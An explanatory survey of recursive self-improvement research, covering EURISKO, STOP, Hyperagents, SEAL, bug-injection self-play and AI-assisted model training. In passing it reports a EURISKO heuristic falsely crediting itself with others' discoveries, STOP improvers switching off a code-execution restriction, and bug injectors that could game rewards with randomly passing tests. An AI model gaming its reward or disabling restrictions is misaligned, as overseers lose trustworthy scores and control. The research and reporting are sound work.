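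EURISKO could usefully modify its own heuristics because of the format in which Lenat stored them. His earlier program, AM, made small changes to Lisp code. This worked for mathematical concepts, because a small change often gave another sensible concept, but the same kind of change to a heuristic almost always gave a useless one. In EURISKO, Lenat split each heuristic into dozens of slots for its conditions, actions and other properties, and small changes then usually produced a meaningful variant.

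EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships. It won the national tournament in 1981 and 1982, the second time after the organisers changed the rules. Each of EURISKO's records also had a slot for its creator. The journalist George Johnson wrote in 1984 that these slots all named Lenat at first, but that as the program played, more and more of them named the heuristic that had produced the record.

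Those slots were also open to abuse. Lenat recounted that one new heuristic quickly rose to almost the maximum Worth, though nobody could see why. It was listing itself as a creator of valuable discoveries that other heuristics had made. Heuristics could also have edited any safeguard written as an ordinary part of EURISKO, so Lenat put a small amount of code where they could not change it.

EURISKO could also credit a result to the wrong cause. In simulated battles, ships with energy guns kept losing because opponents could buy enough armour to be immune to those guns. EURISKO concluded instead that weapons unable to hit anything at one range are probably not worth buying in large numbers. Lenat considered this a good rule, but the program had reached it by mistake.

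EURISKO could also edit the loop that chose its topics, tasks and heuristics, but Lenat reports that its attempts always led to bugs. Testing a heuristic also took about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, because the program might have to create and test a dozen concepts to judge the heuristic. Later systems have the same problem, because they can judge an improver only by letting it improve something.

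### STOP: an improver applied to itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, replaced the heuristics with a short Python program that calls a frozen language model. This program, the improver I, takes a task's scoring function u, a first solution s and the model L, and returns a better solution. A good improver is one whose solutions score well, so its own score is an average over a set D of tasks:

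û(I) = (1/|D|) Σ u( I(u, s, L) ), summed over the tasks (u, s) in D

If an improver's solutions to three tasks score 50%, 60% and 70%, then û is 60%. The improver is itself a piece of code with a score, which is exactly the kind of thing it can improve:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁( û, Iₜ₋₁, L )

The loop works as follows:

1. The first improver, I₀, asks the model for several better versions of whatever code it receives, scores them and returns the best.
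2. I₀ receives its own source code, with û as the scoring function. The model writes several new improvers.
3. I₀ tries each of them on the tasks in D and returns the one with the highest û. This is I₁.
4. I₁ then does the same to its own code, and so on for a set number of rounds.

The main task resembled Lu's puzzle about whether certain digits include an odd number of 1s, but it used ten digits, and some answers in the training data were wrong. Each solution was a program that had to predict the right answers for new numbers. While rewriting itself, the improver didn't show the model this task, so the model couldn't write the answer into the improver.

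With GPT-4, the average score on 50 new puzzles rose from about 61% for I₀ over the first three rounds. With GPT-3.5, it started higher, at 65%, and then fell. Only three of the 25 GPT-3.5 runs gained 3% or more. The score also fell with Mixtral, an open model, but more slowly, because most of its changes were small and harmless.

GPT-3.5 often proposed reasonable changes but implemented them badly. One of its improvers replaced random pieces of text in the code it was given. Short solutions to the puzzle usually still worked afterward, but the improver's own code was longer and often broke. STOP also keeps only one improver at a time, so it has no archive of earlier ones to return to when a round goes wrong. Self-editing therefore seems to need a model that is good enough to begin with.

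GPT-4 mostly rediscovered standard search methods. Its most common idea was beam search, which keeps several of the best solutions and tries to improve each of them. One improver from the tenth round kept the top three and became less adventurous as its budget ran down. (A few others switched off a restriction on running code.) Zelikman and colleagues took a successful improver from the fourth round and tried it on five tasks that had played no part in its development:

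| Task | First solution | With I₀ | With the evolved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between grids of text | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying logical formulas (3-SAT) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Dividing a network (max-cut) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| The number puzzle without wrong answers | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The evolved improver did better on all five, so its advantage extended beyond the number puzzle. But I₀ was a very simple program, and the results don't separate the effect of recursion from the effect of making more attempts to write a good improver. An improver that is good at puzzles may also be no better at improving improvers. Zelikman and colleagues expected the two skills to go together, but û measures only skill at puzzles.

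### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on a similar assumption, that getting better at its tasks also makes it better at modifying itself. This is plausible because both the tasks and the self-modifications involve coding. If the task were writing poetry, improving at it would not make the system better at editing its own code.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, released March 2026, revised November 2026) drops this assumption. Some of the same researchers had also built the Darwin Gödel Machine. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent does the tasks, and the meta agent edits the program, including the meta agent itself. Both start out deliberately crude. The task agent makes one call to a model and returns the response. The meta agent has a command line, a file editor and a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code.

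Each round follows the Darwin Gödel Machine closely, with the same kind of archive and staged tests, but the parent's own meta agent decides what to change and makes the edit. It can look up earlier agents, their scores and the number of rounds left. Because it edits a copy of the whole program, including its own code, an improvement to the meta agent in one round can lead to better edits in all later rounds of that lineage. The rule for drawing parents is nearly the same, except that a "high" score is now judged against the average of the three best agents instead of against 50%.

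Not everything is open to editing:

| The meta agent can change | Stays fixed |
|---|---|
| Prompts and tools | The language models |
| Memory and logs | The tasks and the scoring |
| The code that reads the model's answers and handles errors | The number of rounds and the time limit for each |
| Control flow, including how often to call the model | The rule for drawing parents, except in one experiment |

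People therefore decide where the regress ends. A hyperagent can rewrite how it searches for improvements, but not the criteria for judging them. This keeps runs comparable and stops an agent from raising its score by editing the test. EURISKO needed its protected code for much the same reason.

### Reviewing papers and training robots

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 100 rounds on two unrelated tasks at once. One was to read a machine-learning paper and predict whether a conference had accepted it. The other was to write a reward function, the formula that tells a simulated four-legged robot how well it is doing while it learns to move. During the search, the robot had to learn to walk forward. In the final test, it had to raise its body as high as possible. All scores are on a scale from 0 to 1. They are medians of five runs, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

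| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Same, but the first meta agent makes every edit | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Same, but without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, original | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to these tasks | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
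| Existing human design | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 makes the improvement in reviewing look much larger than it was. Zhang and colleagues point out that the starting agent scored zero because its answers weren't in the required format. Random guesses in the right format would score about 0.5, and one evolved agent that accepted 99% of papers scored 0.49. The improvement in judgement is therefore closer to 20 points than to 71, and the lead over the human-designed reviewer is eight papers in a test of 100.

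The robot scores don't have this formatting problem, although early reward functions often failed to run. The existing human-designed reward function is based directly on height, which teaches the robot to stand as tall as it can. The evolved agents nearly always wrote reward functions that taught it to jump. Jumping is a better solution but harder to find, because the robot must first crouch, briefly losing height.

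When the first meta agent made every edit, 100 rounds usually weren't enough even to fix the format of the reviews. This is good evidence that the later meta agents were better editors. It's weaker evidence that a system needs to edit its own meta agent, since the first one had almost no guidance. The hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine is a fairer comparison, because people had written a sensible fixed procedure for proposing changes. Hyperagents had higher medians on both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant. Self-editing therefore seems to have saved people the work of adapting the procedure by hand, but it didn't clearly produce better results.

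Hyperagents had no advantage on coding, where the older system's assumption is reasonable. With the same models and 80 rounds, their score rose from 0.140 to 0.340 (0.300–0.380) on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, and from 0.084 to 0.267 (0.231–0.280) on the full benchmark. The Darwin Gödel Machine had reached 0.380 and 0.307, respectively.

### What the meta agents changed

At first the meta agent made edits with almost no information about earlier results. Later versions added code that collected recent results and put a summary into the agent's own instructions. Some also kept a history of scores, or changed their approach based on the number of rounds left, making large redesigns early and cautious fixes near the end.

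One lineage added a memory file. According to its notes, agent 55 predicted 63% of acceptance decisions correctly but rejected too many good papers, while agent 64 was more balanced and scored 61%. A later edit softened the instructions too much, and agent 66 accepted 94% of papers and scored 52%. The low score was attributed in the notes to this overcorrection, and the next edit restored explicit grounds for rejection. A fixed procedure that used only the latest failure would have had no record of the earlier attempts. Zhang and colleagues also report learning from agent 54 that structured procedures worked better than telling the model to be "rigorous".

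Nobody asked for these features, but the system gave the meta agent the location of past results and the number of rounds left, so code that used them was fairly natural to add. Zhang and colleagues didn't remove the features one at a time, so it isn't known which helped. Perhaps most of the benefit came from simply reading the test results before editing.

### Measuring the meta agent separately

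A task score can't show whether the meta agent has improved, because it mixes the quality of the task agent with the skill of whatever edited it. Zhang and colleagues therefore introduce a measure called improvement@k, or imp@k. It takes a meta agent M and a task agent A, and lets M make up to k new task agents from A and its descendants:

imp@k = S(A*) − S(A)

S is the score on held-out test tasks, and A* is the new agent that did best on a separate validation set. If A scores 0.20 and A* scores 0.55, then imp@k is 0.35. M is not allowed to edit itself during this test, so the result reflects the skill M already has.

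To see whether that skill was general, they moved hyperagents from the runs on papers and robots to a new task, grading solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. They chose the hyperagent to move by how much its descendants had improved on it:

G(i) = average of (αⱼ − αᵢ) × 0.6ᵈ, over all descendants j of agent i

Here α is an agent's score and d is the number of edits between i and j. Suppose an agent scores 0.4, its child 0.5, its grandchild 0.7 and its great-grandchild 0.6. Then G = (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 0.216) / 3 ≈ 0.07. G resembles the clade measure in the Huxley-Gödel Machine but gives less weight to improvements that came many edits later.

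The table shows imp@50, the gain after 50 rounds of editing, over five runs. In each row, the 95% confidence interval for the median extends from the lowest run to the highest.

| Moved to the new task | Lowest run | Median | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| Meta agent only | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Both | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

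The paper's best evidence is that the evolved meta agents improved a mathematics grader, though they had never edited one before. With the original task agent as the starting point for both, every evolved meta agent gained at least 0.55, while the original meta agent never gained more than 0.13. Transferring the meta agent alone recovered nearly all of the benefit, so the gain didn't come from useful code in the task agent. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine had an imp@50 of 0.0 on the same task.

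Here too, the scores start at zero because of the output format, and part of the 0.63 comes from fixing it. According to one evolved grader's instructions, about 35% of solutions deserve full marks. If that is roughly right, an agent that gave every solution full marks in the correct format would score about 0.35. The evolved meta agents scored well above that, close to the 0.670 of ProofAutoGrader, a grader designed by people. But the original meta agent's score of zero may mostly reflect a failure to notice a formatting error, rather than an inability to improve a grader. A starting agent that already answered in the right format would have made the comparison more informative.

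### Letting agents choose the parents

In one further experiment, Zhang and colleagues moved the boundary outwards and let hyperagents edit the rule for drawing parents. The rule began as a random choice, and the newest agent's version applied in each round. In every run, the agents soon replaced it with a version of a well-known method that adds a bonus to the scores of agents with few children:

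bonus = c √( ln(N + 1) / (n + 1) )

N is the total number of children in the archive, n is the number this agent has, and c sets the weight of the bonus. With N = 50, an agent with no children gets a bonus of about 1.98c, and one with nine children gets about 0.63c.

The average test score on papers and robots was 0.428 (0.407–0.432) with random choice, 0.491 (0.387–0.512) with the editable rule and 0.532 (0.384–0.586) with the human-designed rule. None of the differences was significant. The agents rediscovered sensible methods but kept adding bonuses and adjustments, and the results varied from run to run. The careful human design was at least as good as the editable rule, as with the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine.

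### Whether the gains compound

A better meta agent matters most if it can produce an even better one. To test for this, Zhang and colleagues ran the full system on mathematics grading for 200 rounds, with the meta agent free to edit itself. Runs that began with transferred hyperagents ended at 0.640 (0.550–0.720), and runs that began with the original agent ended at 0.610 (0.510–0.680), which was not a significant difference. They say the result supports the possibility that improvements compound, and note that progress gets harder at higher scores.

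Comparing it with the transfer test makes compounding look less likely. When the transferred meta agents could not edit themselves, they reached 0.630 after 50 rounds. With self-editing allowed and four times as many rounds, they scored only 0.01 higher, and the original agent had almost caught up. The earlier runs gave the transferred agents a head start, which is valuable if rounds are expensive, but there is no sign that these agents kept getting better.

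The task may have left too little room to see such an effect. In another run, which started from ProofAutoGrader and a transferred meta agent, the score rose only from 0.670 to 0.700. On the whole benchmark, which includes the tasks used during the search, it rose from 0.561 to 0.601. If the underlying model can't score above about 0.7, even a much better meta agent could improve the result only slightly. Five runs per method are also too few to detect a small difference.

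Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds in all the experiments. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the fixed tasks and scoring may be the reason, and they say their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* likewise finds that some systems across the field have become better at producing updates in limited settings, but that none has been shown to accelerate reliably.

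Imp@k could test more directly whether improvement compounds. Researchers could save the meta agent after 25, 50, 100 and 200 rounds and give each version the same new task, starting agent and computing budget. If improvement compounds, later versions should keep scoring higher, and the gains should not shrink as the rounds go on. The transfer test compares only the original meta agent with one chosen from a finished run, so it shows that the meta agent improved, but not whether the improvement was speeding up or had already stopped.

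## Changing the model's own weights

Nearly all the systems so far have kept their model frozen, which limits what a better harness can achieve. An agent could also improve by training its model further. Training adjusts the weights θ in many small steps, each of the form

θ′ = θ − η ∇L(θ; D)

D is the training data, and the loss L measures how badly the model does on it. The gradient ∇L has one number for each weight, which shows how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. The learning rate η sets the size of the step.

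### Reading and undoing a change

The edit tool that changed both `timeout = 30` lines can be fixed with a patch that makes it reject repeated matches. A programmer can read that patch and later delete its few lines while keeping most other patches. Training the model to look for repeated phrases would instead change a vast number of weights slightly. No single weight stores what the model learned, and the same weights also help it write database queries or answer questions in French.

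Anyone who saved the old weights can restore them, but that also removes everything the model has learned since. If the third of ten lessons was bad, removing only that lesson usually means restoring the copy saved after the second and repeating the last seven. The repeated lessons may change the model differently this time, because it starts from different weights.

Adapters make a change easier to remove. An adapter leaves a matrix of weights W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

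W′ = W + BA

Suppose a weight matrix W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, and an adapter adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B and A, whose shorter side is 32. Training only B and A adjusts 256,000 numbers instead of 16 million. Deleting the adapter restores the original model exactly, but BA is as hard to interpret as W, and one adapter may hold many learned changes.

Weight updates and harness changes both need testing, but for weight updates, behavioural tests are nearly the only evidence, and they have to cover abilities unrelated to the lesson. Ren and colleagues describe weight updates as slow, long-term consolidation, and harness changes as faster and easier to reverse. However, a lesson in the weights works without the harness having to retrieve it. Zhou and colleagues point out the risk that the model may learn an incidental feature of a successful repair instead of the strategy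 behind it.

### Who chooses the data and who chooses the method

People describe quite different arrangements as a model "training itself". They differ in who controls the parts of the formula above.

| Arrangement | Training data | Loss, update rule and network design | What counts as better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | People | People | People |
| A model chooses its own data | The model | People, except perhaps settings such as η | People |
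| An agent rewrites the training procedure | The agent | The agent | People |

Ordinary training often includes text that a model wrote, but engineers are still choosing the data if they decide what to ask the model for and which answers to keep. A system belongs in the middle row only if the model's own output determines what it learns next. In the last row, the agent can also change how learning works, for example by altering the loss or adding a new kind of layer to the network.

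### SEAL: a model that writes its own training text

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built a system called SEAL in which a model writes a "self-edit", meaning training text for itself and, in some tasks, the training settings. SEAL has two loops, one inside the other. In their first experiment, the model had to absorb facts from short encyclopedia passages:

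1. The model reads a passage C and writes a list of implications. This is the self-edit, SE.
2. The system fine-tunes a copy of the model on this text. Fine-tuning means continuing the training of a finished model on a small amount of new data.
3. The copy answers questions τ about the passage without seeing it.
4. After trying five self-edits for the passage, the system keeps the one that produced the best answers and discards the copies.
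5. After 50 passages, the system trains the original model on the 50 winning self-edits, so that it becomes more likely to write similar ones.

Steps 2 and 3 are the inner loop, which turns a self-edit into new weights:

θ′ = SFT(θ, SE)

SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning. The outer loop looks for weights that make the model write useful self-edits:

maximise over θ: E[ r(SE, τ, θ) ], with SE drawn from the model's output for C

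The reward r is 1 if the copy with weights θ′ does better on τ than the model did before, and 0 otherwise. In the passage experiment, only the best self-edit for each passage received the reward. Zweiger and colleagues also tried more elaborate reinforcement learning methods, but training became unstable.

After two rounds of the outer loop, the model, Qwen2.5-7B, was tested on 974 questions about 200 new passages. In one test it learned each passage separately, and in the other it learned all 200 together.

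| Training text | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| With implications by the model before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| With implications by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| With implications by the model after the outer loop | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage itself taught the model almost nothing, while training on several restatements of it helped a lot. The outer loop added 7.3 points when the model learned passages separately but only 2.8 when it learned them together. Further rounds of the loop brought diminishing returns. SEAL's 0.7-point lead over the much larger GPT-4.1 could easily be luck, since each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points. GPT-4.1 also had not been trained to write text for this particular model.

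The second experiment used puzzles from ARC, in which a solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Here each self-edit specified training settings: whether to train on rotated, resized or otherwise altered copies of the examples, which parts of the text count towards the loss, the learning rate, and the number of passes through the data. A model with a billion weights was trained in the outer loop on 11 puzzles and then wrote five self-edits for each of eight new ones. Of these 40 self-edits, 72.5% led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before the outer loop. Without any fine-tuning, the model solved none of the puzzles.

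The gain is large, but the test was very small. Zweiger and colleagues had selected puzzles that the model could solve with good settings, and a single configuration designed by people scored 100% on them. SEAL may therefore have learned one good default rather than how to suit the settings to each puzzle.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, a 2026 follow-up, defines a self-edit as any executable procedure that a system uses to modify itself, which could include rewriting the harness. The self-edits in both studies are much narrower, consisting only of training data and settings, which a fixed procedure then applies.

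### Forgetting and the cost of each edit

Zweiger and colleagues also gave the model a series of passages, updated it after each one, and retested it on the earlier ones. Accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell as the updates accumulated, although the model never collapsed completely. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in neural networks since the 1980s.

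SEAL's reward does not penalise forgetting. A self-edit that teaches the model a new passage but makes it forget three old ones earns the same reward as one that causes no forgetting. The researchers suggest adding a penalty, but that requires retesting old material. If each update adds one passage and the model is then tested on every passage so far, 100 updates require 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 tests. Testing only a sample of old passages would require fewer tests but could miss some of the forgetting.

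SEAL is slow. Judging one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, because the system has to fine-tune a copy of the model and test it with questions. One round of the outer loop tries five self-edits for each of 50 passages, with three training runs per self-edit. These 750 trials take about six hours on two Nvidia H100 processors. SEAL also needs questions with known answers for every passage, so it can't learn from just any text it finds. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write the questions itself.

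SEAL's method would need far more compute for software repair, because each trial copy of the model would have to work through full coding tasks. Self-play avoids most of that computation by rewarding attempts at a task directly.

### Self-play with bugs

In self-play, a model creates challenges for itself and learns from trying to solve them. The best-known example is AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, applied the idea to software, with one model both breaking programs and repairing them:

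1. As the injector, the model explores a real project, works out how to run its tests, and breaks the code. It might delete a function or undo an old bug fix. It also removes or weakens some tests to hide the bug.
2. Automatic checks confirm that the tests passed before the change and fail after it, and that every changed code file contributes to the failure.
3. As the solver, the model receives the broken project and the missing tests, which specify what the code should do. It typically makes eight attempts at a repair.
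4. Training updates the shared weights using the results of both roles. Some failed repairs become new bugs for the solver.

The solver's reward is +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The injector's reward depends on the share s of attempts that succeed:

r = 1 − 1.8s if 0 < s < 1

r = −0.8 if s = 0 or s = 1

r = −1 if the bug fails the automatic checks

The injector receives a reward of 0.775 for a bug that the solver fixes once in eight attempts, and −0.575 for one that it fixes seven times. The injector's average reward is highest for bugs that the solver fixes about 20% of the time. With harder bugs, the solver too often fails all eight attempts, and the injector receives a penalty.

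The 32-billion-parameter model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro. Throughout training, it scored higher than a copy trained on the same projects with human-written bug reports and tests. The benchmarks describe bugs in ordinary English, and the solver never saw such descriptions during self-play, so its skill carried over to a different kind of instruction.

When Wei and colleagues trained the model only to repair bugs saved from earlier runs, it improved less. Training it only to inject bugs made it worse at repair. Rewarding every valid bug equally worked almost as well as the formula above, which Wei and colleagues suspect is because eight attempts give too noisy an estimate of difficulty. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from producing fresh bugs as the model changes rather than from rewarding bugs of the right difficulty.

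### How the game can stop teaching

Unlike a chess player, who has to get better at chess to win more, a bug injector can earn its reward without helping the solver improve. Wei and colleagues give the example of a test that passes at random 20% of the time, which would earn the injector close to its maximum reward forever and leave the solver nothing to learn. Even an injector that can't write such tests could keep producing one narrow type of bug, making it slightly harder to find each time. Wei and colleagues conclude that self-play should stay close to real code and not run long enough for the injector to discover these strategies.

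Milder forms of the problem have already appeared. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) found that a model with 7 billion weights drifted towards creating difficult but unrealistic bugs. It kept getting better at fixing its own bugs, but its performance on human-written ones rose and then fell. They countered this with a reference set of 900 bugs from people and other models. The solver practised on some of these bugs, and the injector earned extra reward for creating similar ones. This raised the average repair rate by 7.0 points over ordinary self-play, but by only 3.4 points on bugs that people had written or edited.

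A generated task can also be valid and realistic but too hard to learn from. Many training methods score each attempt relative to other attempts at the same task:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

If one attempt in a group of four succeeds, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the successful attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all four fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 63 such groups. The model failed every attempt in 47 and passed every attempt in three, so 79.4% of the groups were useless for training.

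Liang and colleagues added a stronger, frozen model as a teacher and trained the student on the teacher's successful repairs of bugs the student couldn't fix. The student's score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 27.7% to 31.7%, while self-play without a teacher reached 29.1%. The teacher scored 38.5%, so part of the student's improvement came from learning from a better model rather than from its own discoveries.

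### Choosing tasks that target weaknesses

Socratic-SWE, a successor to Self-Play SWE-RL, keeps a single model in both roles but bases new tasks on the model's past mistakes. Xiao, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Socratic-SWE*, used a second model to turn records of earlier attempts into short descriptions of recurring failures and useful strategies. The main model then writes repair tasks that exercise them. Its reward for each task is

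R = V × cos(g, G)

V is 1 if the task passes the automatic checks and 0 otherwise. The vector g is the direction in which practising the task would move the weights, and G is the corresponding direction for a trusted set of tasks. The cosine is 1 if the directions match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The formula therefore rewards tasks that would move the weights in a useful direction, without anyone needing to know what the individual weights mean.

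Socratic-SWE raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on SWE-bench Verified from 42.6% to 50.4% in three rounds, using 36,000 generated tasks. Self-Play SWE-RL reached 47.0% with the same model and budget, a difference of 17 of the 500 tasks. Socratic-SWE also came first on the other three benchmarks. When Xiao and colleagues removed the descriptions of past mistakes, the score fell to 46.2%, so most of the advantage depends on them. Having the small model write the descriptions itself lowered the score by only 0.6 points, so the gain didn't require help from a stronger model.

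The model gained less in each of the five rounds (3.6, 2.2, 2.0, 1.2 and 0.4 points) and ended at 52.0%. Xiao and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the fixed collection of projects, which offered fewer and fewer new weaknesses to work on. More projects might delay the slowdown, but the team did not test this.

In all of these self-play systems, the model controls only which problems it practises on. People choose the projects, the checks, the reward formulas, the training algorithm and the number of rounds. In Socratic-SWE they also choose the trusted tasks, which determine the direction that counts as improvement.

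### doubleAI's changes during training

In November 2026, the company doubleAI published an experiment that gives an agent much more control. According to *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026), the agent watches a neural network during training, looks for things the network is failing to learn, and can change the data, the objective, the update rule or the architecture. This is the company's own account, and it describes the results as early.

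The agent's most unusual changes are "code layers", small programs that it inserts into the network. Ordinary training can then adjust how much the network relies on each one. To decide where a layer might help, the agent measures what the network needs but can't yet supply. The agent devised this measurement, which doubleAI calls the "phantom gradient".

One test used CLRS-Text, a collection of problems based on standard algorithms. A normally trained network solved problems of the sizes it had practised on but was only 33% accurate at sizes in between, as if it could sort lists of 8 or 16 numbers but not 12. Training for twice as long did not fix this, but adding code layers during training raised accuracy to 79%. In another experiment, doubleAI found that adding the same layers at the start of training gave different results.

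These problems suit the method unusually well because an algorithm follows an exact rule, which a short program can apply to an input of any size. doubleAI acknowledges that code can't replace the many statistical patterns a network learns from large amounts of data, and most of what a coding agent does depends on such patterns.

In the experiment closest to self-modification, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted as the agent and modified itself. It added a code layer that reads the model's internal activity, and its accuracy on two mathematics competitions, AIME 2026 and HMMT 2026, rose from 64% to 71%. The competitions contain only a few dozen problems, so the gain amounts to a handful of them. It is also unclear from the scores whether the layer improved the model's reasoning or mainly gave it more computation. Ding and colleagues' method could help answer that question.

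Code layers complicate the contrast between code and weights. A person can read a code layer and quickly delete it. But if the network was trained with the layer in place, the surrounding weights have adapted to it, so deleting it would not produce the network that would have developed without it.

### Cost or principle

Few of the methods that Zhou and colleagues surveyed change the model's weights, in large part because of the cost. Each run of Self-Play SWE-RL used 512 H100 processors. Repeated training cycles are especially rare. Among the other methods they describe, Agent-RLVR reports a single training cycle, and the HELIX study proposes alternating between improving the harness and training the model but stops before the training.

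Cost can't be the whole explanation. A round of SEAL takes 12 processor-hours, and renting that time would cost far less than the $22,000 spent on the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run. Access also matters, because the best models are available only over the internet and researchers who want to change weights have to work with weaker ones. After three rounds of training, Socratic-SWE's model solved 50.4% of SWE-bench Verified using mini-SWE-agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 20 points higher in the same harness without extra training. For most developers, switching to a better model is easier than training a weaker one. The companies that own the strongest models face neither obstacle, and they already use AI in building their successors.

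These experiments give no reason to think a system can't usefully change its own weights, but they do show difficulties that more computing power won't remove. A system has to notice damage to abilities it wasn't trying to change, and it can't easily remove a single bad lesson from its weights. Self-play also needs a source of realistic tasks, because the reward alone doesn't keep them useful. Changes to a harness can cause similar problems, as happened with the agents whose skill libraries decayed, but people can read the harness's files and remove some of the faults.

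One compromise is to train only the model that writes the changes. Zhou and colleagues describe Harness-R1, which trains one model to repair the harness of a second, frozen agent. The reward is the change in the agent's score after the repair. The scored tasks include some the agent had already solved, so a patch that breaks old abilities reduces the reward. Each patch is ordinary code that people can read and undo, but the skill of writing patches is stored in the first model's weights. The reported tests covered online shopping, household tasks and databases, but not repairing software projects.

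## Writing the code that trains the next model

The companies that own the strongest models already use them to prepare the next training run. The models write training software, run experiments and speed up kernels, which are small programs that perform basic operations, such as matrix multiplication, on a chip. People choose the goals and approve the results. Once trained, the new model does the same work for its successor.

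This loop is wider and slower than one in which a program edits itself. When the Darwin Gödel Machine improves its editing tool, the next version can use it immediately with the same frozen model. In the wider loop, the current model's weights and harness may never change, and its work takes effect in a different model months later. Company staff also contribute throughout, so it is hard to tell how much of a new model's improvement came from the old model. doubleAI's agent falls between the two, since it altered networks while they were training.

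### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, usually works on its users' problems. In 2025 its developers reported that they had also used it on the software that trains Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve runs on. The search works like this:

1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that runs the program and scores it.
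2. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier program from its database, along with a few other good ones, and puts their code and scores into a prompt.
3. Gemini proposes changes to the marked parts. A fast model supplies many ideas, and a stronger one supplies fewer but better ones.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program, starting with cheap tests so that bad candidates drop out early.
5. Good programs go into the database, and the search returns to step 2.

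To multiply large matrices, a chip must cut them into tiles small enough for its fast memory, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that picks the size. Its developers collected matrix shapes from real use, guided the search with half of them and tested the result on the other half. The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new rule than with the one experts had written, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The task suits automatic search well because tile size affects speed but not the mathematics, and speed is easy to measure.

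The gap between 23% and 1% follows from Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of a job becomes s times faster, the whole job takes

(1 − f) + f/s

of its original time. With s = 1.23, a total saving of 1% means that f is about 0.05, so the kernel took roughly a twentieth of the training time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5%.

AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide, and simplified a circuit for one of the company's future AI chips. Its developers called the gains moderate and said that feedback into the next version of the system takes months. Gemini contributed to its successor, but they did not show that a model trained with the faster kernel was any better at running AlphaEvolve, so there was no evidence that the gains compound.

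Later models are much better at this kind of work. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe one test in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). Each new Claude model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Favaro and Clark warn that the starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so the result does not imply a 52-fold speed-up in real training.

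### What the laboratories report

Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures in 2026 on how much of their own work AI does:

| Company | Measure | Before | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of merged code written by Claude | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May |
| Anthropic | Code merged per engineer per day, relative to 2024 | 1 | 8, second quarter |
| Anthropic | Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | About 26%, six months earlier | 76%, May |
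| OpenAI | Agent-workdays per human workday in research | Below 1, until June 2026 | 3.1, mid-August |

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in April that AI wrote or co-wrote a similar share of OpenAI's code, according to DeepLearning.AI's *RSI Is the New AGI*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher now uses more than $600 of model output a day at customer prices. Both companies sell coding agents, and they produced these figures themselves. In Anthropic's case, another copy of Claude judged whether the coding tasks had succeeded.

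Building a model also involves deciding which experiments to run and what the results mean, and there is less evidence that AI systems can do this. In one experiment, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

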